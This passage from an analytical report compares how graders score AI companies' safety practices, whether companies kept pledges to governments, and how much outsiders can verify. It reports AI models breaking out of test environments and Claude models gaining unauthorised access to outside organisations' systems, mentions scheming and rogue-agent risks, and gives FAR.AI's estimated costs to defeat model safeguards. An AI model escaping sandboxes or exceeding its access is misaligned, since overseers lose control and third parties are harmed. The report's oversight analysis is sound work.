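The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because SaferAI averages the four dimensions. Anthropic's scores are uneven, from 21% on risk analysis to 49% on governance, while OpenAI's all lie between 28% and 38%. Multiplying the published scores instead would put OpenAI slightly ahead.

### Grading what companies do

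Other graders try to account for companies' conduct. AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies in seven areas with fixed weights. Risk assessment counted for 27% and preventing models from scheming against their developers for 21%, while areas such as security and support for safety research counted for less. As of July 2025, the overall scores were 27% for Anthropic, 21% for Google DeepMind, 17% for OpenAI, 5% for Meta, 3% each for xAI and Microsoft, and 1% for DeepSeek. Anthropic scored 68% for boosting safety research but 3% each for preparing for extreme security threats and preventing scheming.

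The Future of Life Institute assesses a wider range of topics and relies more on judgment. For its Summer 2026 index, its staff collected evidence up to June 3 and grouped the 37 indicators into six domains. The Safety Frameworks domain covers documents. The Risk Assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out on their current models and excludes stated commitments. The Current Harms domain includes safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use. The other domains are Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing.

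The seven experts then used the evidence to give each company one letter grade per domain, though not every expert graded every domain. They decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The grading scales described absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A, or none could. The experts also received a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they wouldn't mistake a different legal system for a lack of interest in safety. The institute converted the letters into numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

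| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The highest grade in any domain was Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing. The weakest domain was Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in Risk Assessment. OpenAI led that domain with a score of 2.54, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The reviewers still found serious gaps in Risk Assessment. For example, no company had run a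 trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

### Why one company can get 82%, 34% and C+

The table below sets the four exercises side by side for companies that appear in at least two of them.

| Company | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | AI Lab Watch | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 27% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 74% | 17% | 33% | C |
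| Google DeepMind | 75% | 21% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | 3% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 58% | not graded | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 48% | 5% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | not graded | 3% | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 1% | not graded | F |

Anthropic's two scores, 82% and 34%, differ mostly because the assessments used different standards. The 2023 assessment checked whether a company's policies matched a list of practices that the government had just recommended, and it gave half marks for a plausible "maybe". SaferAI compared frameworks with risk management in industries that have had decades to learn it, and it gave a tenth of the marks for a passing mention. The lower score therefore does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's policies got worse.

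The graders also assessed different material. The 2023 group read statements that companies had prepared for a summit. SaferAI read only the frameworks, and for Anthropic it used version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's experts considered Anthropic's newer framework along with the company's tests, benchmark results, whistleblowing policy and dealings with the military. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B- for its framework and a D+ for its plans to control far more capable AI.

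The effect is clearest for Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta is one point ahead in SaferAI's results but has less than a quarter of Google DeepMind's score in AI Lab Watch's. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's used more discretionary language. A grader who also counts published safety research will rate Google DeepMind higher. The company complained that SaferAI's 2025 report ignored some of its safety efforts, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

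The complaint is accurate, but SaferAI had left those efforts out on purpose. Its first assessment, in 2024, covered all public documents, including research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. It later assessed only the frameworks, because a research paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework is a promise to keep doing it. Companies also differ in how much they publish, and counting everything would favour the large ones. As a result, a company that does more than it has promised may get no credit for the extra work.

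Graders who read the same document can report their assessments very differently. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain but left the scoring to its own experts. SaferAI gave OpenAI's April 2025 framework 33%, and the Institute's experts gave it a C+. Neither made an obvious mistake. They used different scales, a percentage of an ideal and a panel's letter grade, and no formula converts one into the other.

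### How reliable the grades are

All the exercises rely on judgments that equally competent graders could make differently, so small differences between companies' grades mean little. Stelling and colleagues admit that reasonable people might disagree about whether a passage addresses a criterion partly (25%) or moderately (50%). The Future of Life Institute reports that its experts differed over DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral in the governance domain. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies, which can be read as a clean record or a lack of information.

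The institute keeps individual grades confidential. This may help experts to be frank about companies that fund research in their field, but it hides how much they disagreed. A C could mean everyone thought a company was mediocre, or that half the panel gave it an A and the other half an F. Publishing the spread for each grade, without names, would show which was true. Alaga and colleagues recommend doing this for surveys.

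The grades are even harder to interpret because each expert sets their own weights. One expert may care mostly about whether a company tests for biological weapons risks, and another about lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, but a reader can't tell which concern produced the grade. Grades may also change when an expert leaves the panel, even if no company has changed anything.

Letter grades make small differences look large. OpenAI's 2.28 counts as a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, and the institute itself calls it a C+ at one point. If one expert had raised OpenAI's grade in one domain by a full letter, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.02, about enough for a C+. Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud is meaningless. But no plausible disagreement between experts would put DeepSeek level with Anthropic, so the broad tiers are more trustworthy than the exact order.

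The choice of indicators also reflects the graders' opinions. In the Information Sharing domain, the institute counts whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. A company might reject the prohibition and still share a lot of information. Mistral, which came last with an F, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Mistral's grade gives it a reason to object, but the objection could still be valid, because any index rewards companies that share the graders' idea of safety.

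At SaferAI, one researcher scored the criteria in three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team continued until few disagreements remained. SaferAI also does the most to let others check its work. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it publishes the score, the supporting passages from the framework, its reasoning, and suggestions for improvement. This comes to more than 100,000 words about roughly 100 pages of frameworks. The 2023 group did something similar on a smaller scale, with an open spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own scores and see how the totals change.

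Publishing the reasoning behind scores lets readers find the ones that look wrong. For example, SaferAI gave both OpenAI and xAI 50% for their pause commitments. OpenAI firmly promises to halt development at its Critical threshold, while xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are material and unjustifiable. SaferAI describes xAI's promise as heavily hedged and says that hedged promises score less. A reader might well think that the two companies deserve different scores, and can use the published reasoning to explain why, which wouldn't be possible if the grades were confidential.

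SaferAI also discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. This help could have raised G42's rank without any favouritism, because a company that writes its framework with its grader will tend to cover the grading criteria. The rank still warrants some caution.

Four exercises put Anthropic first, but the graders are not independent of one another. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, also co-wrote the 2023 review. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and draws on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. People in this field read each other's work and share many assumptions about good practice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent graders would be.

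### Would a good grade show that the risk is acceptable?

No company has earned a good grade yet, though graders hope that one eventually will. Even a good grade wouldn't show that the company's models pose an acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a framework contains certain commitments, not whether those commitments are any good. A company could get credit for clearly defined capability thresholds that are too high to identify a dangerous model in time, or for promising an audit even if it hires incompetent auditors.

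SaferAI likewise grades companies on whether they set an explicit limit on the risk they accept, but its checklist for that criterion doesn't require the limit to be low. A company could meet the requirement by stating that it would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Asking for the statement is still useful, because the public could then object to the limit.

Grades that take account of conduct have a different weakness. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the Future of Life Institute's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The overall grade averages very different things, so a company could raise it by publishing a better whistleblowing policy while its plans for controlling advanced AI stayed as poor as before. Whistleblowing policies are valuable, but they are no substitute for such plans. For anyone worried about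 catastrophe, the domain grades are a better starting point than the overall grade.

The GovAI rubric comes closest to measuring what matters, because its credibility criterion assesses whether a framework would keep risk acceptable. An A from experts with inside access and good evidence would be very informative, but Alaga and colleagues expect that scientific evidence for frameworks will often not exist yet. They regard agreement among experts as a weaker indicator because experts may be biased. Until there is better evidence, an A for credibility would mostly show that well-informed people had confidence in the framework.

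Almost no grade accounts for how dangerous a company's models would be without safeguards. Anthropic has the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, but the institute also says that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. DeepSeek has an F, but it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to grade. The company with better safety practices could still pose the greater risk, because it has more dangerous capabilities to control.

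A grader needs a limit to judge whether that risk is acceptable, and companies have not supplied one. All twelve companies that SaferAI assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept in terms that outsiders can verify.

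## Have companies kept the promises they made to governments?

Companies have kept some of their promises to governments, mainly promises to publish or join things they had other reasons to publish or join. For harder promises, such as protecting models from theft, there is often no public evidence of whether companies have kept them. Governments asked for the promises but seldom arranged to check them, so researchers, campaigners and journalists have done most of the checking.

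### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more signed up that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

The research team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the government's wording. The commitment on public reporting, for example, became seven indicators, including whether a company reports its model's limitations and whether it reports its safety evaluations. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. The team counted only what companies had published about themselves, not leaks or news reports.

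The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Average scores varied more by commitment than by company.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and safety | 64% |
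| Research risks to society and support safety teams | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-team models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Use AI on major problems such as climate change, and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 17% |

The last figure is slightly uncertain because Wang and colleagues' summary doesn't match their detailed scores. The summary reports an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The detailed scores give the software company Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero, though weight security would still come last.

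A zero means the researchers found no public document showing that the company had done what it promised. It does not prove that the company broke its promise. Companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company might protect its weights well and publish nothing about it. It might have a good reason, because a detailed account of its security could help a thief. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to score 67% on weight security, which suggests that other companies could safely publish more.

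High scores can mislead too. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, yet most of these got full scores for marking such content. The eight companies that did averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

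Wang and colleagues trace much of the uncertainty to the design of the commitments. The White House created no mechanism to monitor what companies did or to inform the public about it, and it never defined how much action would be enough. Companies could therefore judge their own compliance. Salesforce said it rewarded outsiders who find flaws, but did not specify that its reward programme covered AI systems. Meta said that publishing documents about its models met the commitment to share information, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done about each commitment, though the page is still the company's own account.

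The commitments also had a gap that no monitoring could have closed. When the White House announced them, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that companies had promised to red-team their models but not to base release decisions on the results. A company could therefore find a model dangerous and release it anyway without breaking its promise to test.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, AI companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Tech Monitor reported that they would stop developing any product whose risks they could not mitigate. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the commitments, said at the time that they would "obviously have to be accompanied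 by other regulatory measures".

METR's list of published frameworks covers twelve companies, including ten of the sixteen original signatories and Nvidia, which joined the commitments later. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had the least to do because they already had frameworks when they signed. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and did not publish a finished version until August.

Six original signatories were still missing from METR's list in December 2025, ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The absence of Mistral and Z.ai matters most because both are prominent enough for the Future of Life Institute to grade them.

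The companies had promised more than to publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025) set up a Seoul Commitment Tracker and reported on February 19, days after the deadline, that most of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed at least one component of their promise. Meta is also on METR's list, so the two groups differ mainly in what they counted. METR lists companies that have published a document, while the Midas Project also checked whether the document contained what the company had promised.

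Governments could have asked at the Paris summit which companies had met the deadline, but the hosts had shifted the event's focus to investment, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Participants presented the companies' frameworks in hotels around the city, at meetings they had hastily organised themselves. Companies that had published nothing faced some criticism from non-profits, but the commitments made in Seoul set out no other consequence.

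### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over the Seoul commitments concerns Google, which did publish a framework. On March 25, 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro for anyone to use for free and advertised it as the best model on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety testing.

According to a timeline later compiled by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch on April 3 that there was no model card, the document in which a company usually reports a model's abilities and safety tests, because the release was "experimental". On April 9, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had been involved. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) described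 the missing report as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the White House and at an international summit.

Google published a model card on April 16, alongside a "preview" version that PauseAI considers essentially the same model. The card did not mention any outside testing. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Google published further technical reports until June without naming the testers or stating whether a government had taken part.

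On August 29, sixty British parliamentarians sent an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI organised it, and its members emailed their MPs to ask for signatures, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. In the letter, which PauseAI (2025) published, the signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and asked when it would publish safety reports for future models. Browne warned that if leading companies treated safety commitments as optional, they might race to deploy ever more powerful AI without proper safeguards.

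A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul, and that the AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google also said it had given the institute the model only after releasing it in March.

In its own analysis, PauseAI is more careful than the headlines. It says Google violated the spirit of the commitment to assess risks before deployment, and explicitly violated the commitment to explain how governments are involved. The first charge is hard to prove because Google says it tested the model internally before release, and the commitment requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The second is stronger because Google declined to answer a direct question on this point. Even so, the wording PauseAI quotes sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it complied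 in August. An explanation is most useful when a model comes out, and by then people had been using this one for five months, but nobody had the authority to decide whether Google had broken either commitment.

The public pressure did get Google to disclose some information. Google published the model card a week after Fortune's article, then mentioned outside testers, and finally confirmed the institute's role after the parliamentarians' letter. These disclosures required little of the company. The letter also asked for a timetable for future reports, which was more demanding, but the parliamentarians who signed it couldn't make Google set one.

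### The pledges of 2026

Governments have continued to collect promises, and some of the newer ones are easier to check. In September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In December the White House's AI task force added deadlines, which the 2023 commitments had lacked. By December 31, the companies are to launch internal safety teams and arrange partnerships with outside evaluators. By January 31, 2027, they are to have internal controls and independent committees to review compliance. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines.

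The deadlines at least let outsiders know when to ask whether companies have kept their promises. However, a company can announce a safety team or committee without giving it the power to delay a release, so meeting the deadlines won't prove much by itself. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

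The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on November 9, 2026, has a broader membership but sets no dates. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil-society groups, including the grader SaferAI. The declaration remained open to new signatories, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

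*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Nvidia and xAI are not on the published lists either. So only two of the six companies in the White House accord also signed in Paris.

Some of the Paris promises are firm. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies much easier to compare.

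The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing practices. A company that now allows very little outside testing could continue as before and claim to be keeping its word. The declaration also sets no common limit on risk, no penalty, and no procedure for judging compliance. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no means of enforcement. In September, speaking only for themselves, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had gone further and called for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

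Failing to keep a promise may count little against a company. Mistral, for example, still had no full framework in mid-2026, yet it signed a declaration in Paris that cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork for further cooperation.

It is unclear which companies, if any, have promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles of December 4. LaCasse calls Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI signatories, but The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says only that the organisers developed the principles with these companies, which does not mean that the companies promised to follow them.

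In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued a code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima process, with eleven commitments on matters such as risk management, technical standards and transparency. Wang and colleagues note that companies did not sign it the way they signed the White House commitments. Instead, since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has invited developers to answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code, and it publishes the answers. This resembles the regular, standard report that Wang and colleagues recommend, which would match a company's actions to its commitments. Using the same questions for everyone makes it easier to compare companies and to notice which ones have not answered. But companies choose whether to take part and describe their own conduct, so anyone who doubts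 an answer would still need an audit or other independent evidence.

### Cheap promises and convenient ones

Companies have to some extent kept the cheap and visible promises and neglected the rest, but they did badly on some cheap and visible ones too. Eight of the sixteen White House signatories scored zero on their commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, although a large company can easily afford such a scheme and has good reason to advertise it. None of the sixteen got credit for helping citizens to understand AI, which is public by nature and need not cost much either.

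Companies seem more likely to keep promises that suit their other interests. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations, which may put customers off. All sixteen had also joined a forum for sharing information, because membership of a US government consortium counted, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that let the government test their models directly.

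This also makes it hard to know how much the promises achieved. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September 2023 scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They scored each company only once, after it signed, so they can't separate what a company did because of its promise from what it would have done anyway.

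The evidence on whether companies keep expensive promises is weaker still. Protecting model weights against a capable thief is expensive but largely invisible to the public, so a study of public documents can't show whether the low scores reflect poor security or secrecy. The Gemini dispute is more informative about cost. A model card takes little work to write, but having it ready on release day may mean delaying a product that is otherwise finished.

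## Can outsiders see enough to tell whether a framework is followed?

Outsiders can usually tell whether a company has published the documents its framework promises, but rarely whether it tested its models properly, kept its safeguards on or followed its own rules when deciding to release a model, because most of the evidence stays inside the company. Some companies, Anthropic in particular, have begun to give outside evaluators access, but the companies choose the evaluators and limit what they can publish.

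### What each document reveals

A framework sets out what a company intends to do but contains little about any particular model. Readers have to look for that in the model card, also called a system card. There the company selects and interprets the test results but generally doesn't publish the raw data, so readers can't judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

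Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under its current policy, each report must cover every released model, plus unreleased models in internal use if they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and list notable cases in which its safeguards differed from what it last reported. The August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers an unreleased system called Model 2 and describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of AI.

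Even then, much of the information isn't public. Anthropic may redact material to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy, though it promises to disclose each redaction. The board and the executives who approve a risk report also receive colleagues' criticisms of it, but the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing those criticisms.

A safeguard can fail for a long time without outsiders noticing. Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that Anthropic introduced biological-weapons classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but did not run them until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people could use these platforms, and many of the outside vendors that vetted these users could not have screened out even a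 fairly unsophisticated attacker. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so no reviewer saw the exchanges that should have been flagged.

Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most had an innocent explanation, since 757 came from the company's own teams and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. But nobody could have discovered the gap by reading the framework or the system cards. The public learned of it because Anthropic, to its credit, disclosed it. Outsiders can't tell which other companies have similar undisclosed gaps.

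Sometimes even the company doesn't know whether its framework is being followed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

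### Promises too vague to check

Even full access would not let outsiders check a vague promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses. Frameworks are also often unclear about who makes the final decision or can veto it, so outsiders can't tell whether the right person decided.

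Companies are just as vague about how much risk they will accept, using words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a company stated a limit, outsiders could compare its risk estimates with that limit and would notice if the company later raised the limit. Without one, as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company sets its tolerance implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders have little to hold it to.

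Many frameworks also promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now. Outsiders can't assess these safeguards until they exist, and by then the dangerous model may exist too. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may be more useful to companies that want to improve their own risk management than to outsiders who want to hold them to account.

They accept that some of this discretion may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain. Anthropic has tried to define one threshold more precisely, as the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If a precise rule turns out to measure the wrong thing, the company must either follow a bad rule or change it in public.

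### Five routes to better evidence

People who want more than the published documents have five main sources. They differ in how much they depend on the company's goodwill.

| Route | Who grants access | Who pays | What the public may learn | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | The company, by agreement | Taxpayers | What the institute or the company chooses to release | Yes, in Britain and the United States |
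| External review of risk reports | The company | Donors, the evaluator or the company | The reviewer's findings, minus the company's redactions | Yes, except where its own policy requires a review |
| Commissioned compliance audits | The company | The company | What the company chooses to release | Yes, by changing its policy |
| Independent tests of released models | Nobody, if anyone can use the model | The tester | Whatever the tester thinks is safe to publish | Not easily, though it can close accounts |
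| Whistleblowers | Nobody, because they already have it | The whistleblower, who may lose a career | What they are willing and legally free to disclose | No, but it can limit what staff see |

Government institutes don't take funding from the companies, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. But a company can turn down both the British institute and the American review, and the British institute received Gemini 2.5 only after Google had released it. The American tests are also classified, so the public can't use the results to judge whether a company has followed its framework, though they may help officials protect the country.

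### Evaluators inside the company

METR has done the most extensive published reviews of a company's risk assessments. Earlier, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that it had not audited anything and was not providing meaningful oversight. Its early evaluations were informal pilots, for which companies gave it some non-public access and computing credits.

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the August report and relied only on its internal version. Anthropic could veto that review too, but it did not veto or redact either one.

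In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto their findings, but it can still require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

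This gave METR much more evidence to examine, but METR could publish less of what it found most useful. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to say that this evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, which is harder because much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

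The access did lead METR to disagree with Anthropic in a way that readers of the public report could not easily have done themselves. Anthropic had judged that its July models' effect on research posed a low risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So even people with extensive access can be unsure whether a company has reached the point at which its framework demands more.

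Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a report only if the report covers a model that the company itself concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and if the redactions are so extensive that readers can't meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, judge whether the redactions are that extensive. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review, and reviewers have needed its approval. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out.

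Other companies have opened up on a smaller scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them. The companies redacted nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions that the report notes. All four took part voluntarily, and a pilot like this provides no information about companies that decline to participate.

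Who pays an evaluator also affects how far readers can trust it. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the firms they checked no longer chose and paid them. METR, which seeks donations, reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic's other main partner is the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it may want to stay on good terms with a leading supplier.

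### Auditing procedure and auditing substance

An auditor can check whether a company followed the steps in its framework, or whether those steps kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and its policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might check that the company published its risk report on time and that the right executives approved it, but doesn't have to say whether the report is convincing.

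METR's work on the February 2026 report shows how much a procedural check can miss. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its usual tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems:

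- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so a respondent who thought the chance was 40% would have looked the same as one who thought it was zero.
- Five employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them privately, which could have made them less willing to report a high risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
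- Even if AI could not automate research fully, it might speed up progress enough to be dangerous.

METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because METR's own tests and months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate such research. A reviewer who checked only procedure could have given Anthropic a perfect score, because the company wrote the report, had it approved and published it.

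Procedural reviews are still worth having because they cost less, rely less on scarce expertise and leave less room for argument. In 2024 Anthropic checked its own compliance and found that it had finished some evaluations three days late, a lapse that Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. It also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. This omission matters more than the delay, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, but it was assessing itself.

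### Testing the product

Anyone who can pay for access can test a released model without the company's help. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the non-profit FAR.AI compared four leading models by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way around each model's safeguards against chemical, biological and computer attacks, among other dangers. A method counted as reliable if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas.

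| Model | Company | Estimated cost to defeat the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for every area tested, or $24 for computer attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | No reliable attack found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No reliable attack found; more than $14,000 |

Google's result is much closer to xAI's than their overall safety grades from the Future of Life Institute would suggest (a C for Google DeepMind and an F for xAI). Tests like this can catch weaknesses that don't show in a broad grade. FAR.AI also concluded that every weakness it found had a known defence, so the weaker companies can't easily argue that better protection was technically impossible.

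FAR.AI acknowledges that the figures have limits. They measure the cost of finding an attack with FAR.AI's own tools, and a skilled attacker could probably do better. The two strongest models withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried, but that doesn't prove they would withstand others.

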